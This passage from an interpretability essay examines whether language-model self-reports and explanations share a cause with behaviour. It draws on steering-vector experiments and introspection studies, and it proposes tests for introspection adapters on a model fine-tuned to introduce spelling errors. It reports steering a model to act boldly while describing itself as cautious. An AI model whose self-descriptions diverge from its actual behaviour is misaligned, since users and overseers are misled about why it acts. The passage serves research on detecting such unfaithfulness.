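With only one vector, choices and reports must have a common source. But the vector may simply make the idea of risk more prominent, which would favour both the risky option in a choice and the word "risk" in a self-description. For one model trained to be safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A report produced by this prominence would still be grounded if grounding means that the report and the behaviour share an internal cause. Morris and Plunkett would count it as bypassing, because the tendency to choose risky options plays no part in producing the word.

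In models without such fine-tuning, self-reports and behaviour can have quite separate causes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added directions to the activations of four open-weight models and measured the effects on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. They expressed each effect as a multiple of the typical variation among random directions, and counted only effects above 3.5 as real. Directions taken from the models' own choices had a median effect of 42 on behaviour but only 1.8 on self-reports. Directions taken from descriptions of risk-loving people changed self-reports in most tests and behaviour in none.

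Directions derived from explicit instructions, such as an order to take maximum risks, seemed to affect both behaviour and self-reports. But only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained once the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a general tendency to pick larger quantities. They also combined one direction for behaviour with another for self-reports to make a model act more boldly while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of the combinations designed to produce such a mismatch.

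These results don't contradict those of Atkinson and colleagues, who trained specific preferences into a model until its reports matched them. But they show why we need to test case by case whether a report and the behaviour share a cause.

Intervening on a model's internal state can also mislead. Morris and Plunkett point out that if a model reports thinking about bread after a "bread" vector is injected, the vector may just have made it say "bread". They find one result from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* more convincing, in which Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected concept in about 20% of trials and its production version raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An "all caps" vector, for example, has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could directly make the model report an injection.

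*Can LLMs Introspect?* offers the simpler explanation that the model detects only that something is unusual. When an odd prompt pushed four open-weight models towards a concept, the models often misidentified this as an injection. The paper also argues that a causal link is not enough to show self-monitoring. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold responds to its internal state without representing that state as its own. This distinction matters for claims about introspection, but a user who wants to know why a loan was refused needs only a report that depends on the right cause.

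A report can also respond to a change in the model's state and still be a poor guide to the state the user cares about. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate their own emotional states with numbers. Steering the activations changed the ratings as expected, but asking the question disturbed the state, and the ratings did not track what the state had been beforehand. An adapter that someone switches on after the backbone has acted needs to explain that earlier state.

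### Applying the test to an explanatory adapter

Atkinson and colleagues did not test an adapter trained to explain. The procedure proposed below would test one, an introspection adapter A, on a model with a habit implanted by a fine-tuning LoRA Δ. A is off while the model acts, so it can't cause both the behaviour and the report. The procedure therefore scores the parts of Δ.

1. **Score the behaviour.** With A off, give the model prompts that bring out the habit. For the model that introduces errors when asked to fix spelling, these would be spelling requests. Vary the strength of Δ from zero to full, and score each of its outputs by its effect on the misspelled words.
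2. **Score the report.** Switch A on and keep it at full strength. Ask the model about its unusual habits, vary the strength of Δ again, and score the same outputs by their effect on the words that name the habit. Leave out stock phrases, which A could produce for any model.
3. **Compare the two lists.** Calculate the cosine similarity, then do the same for the report and the model's answers to unrelated questions. If a few layers of Δ influence everything the model writes, both similarities will be high, and only the difference between them is informative.
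4. **Intervene.** Switch off the parts of Δ that matter most for the misspellings and check whether the report changes. As a control, switch off equally many parts that matter little.

The fourth step could mislead if the report changes for the wrong reason. Introspection adapters often attribute habits from their own training to a model that has none, so any weakening of Δ might replace the correct report with a stock one. A better intervention would replace the important parts of Δ with those from a model that has a different habit, such as misspelling only names. A grounded report should then describe the new habit.

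The adapter's report might also reflect only the topic of the fine-tuning, in this case spelling, rather than the model's learned habit. It would help to test several models trained on the same topic but with opposite habits, such as adding errors and correcting them, because a report based on the topic alone would be the same for all of them.

A verbalizer for an ordinary frozen backbone has no Δ to score, but researchers could score the backbone's own activations instead. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) did something similar in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, for explanations that Gemma 2 models wrote without an adapter. They used activation patching to measure how much each layer and token position contributed to an answer and to the explanation that followed it, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. On a task of judging whether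 one sentence follows from another, the similarity was 0.26 for the 9-billion-parameter base model and 0.41 for its chat version.

The answer was already in the models' context when they wrote their explanations, so part of the similarity may come from justifying that answer. Any sensible explanation will also depend on the important words in the question, whether or not it gives the model's real reason. To test whether an explanation reflects the real reason, researchers could take two backbones that give the same answer to the same question for different known reasons, and swap the activations that carry those reasons. A grounded explanation would then change even though the answer stayed the same.
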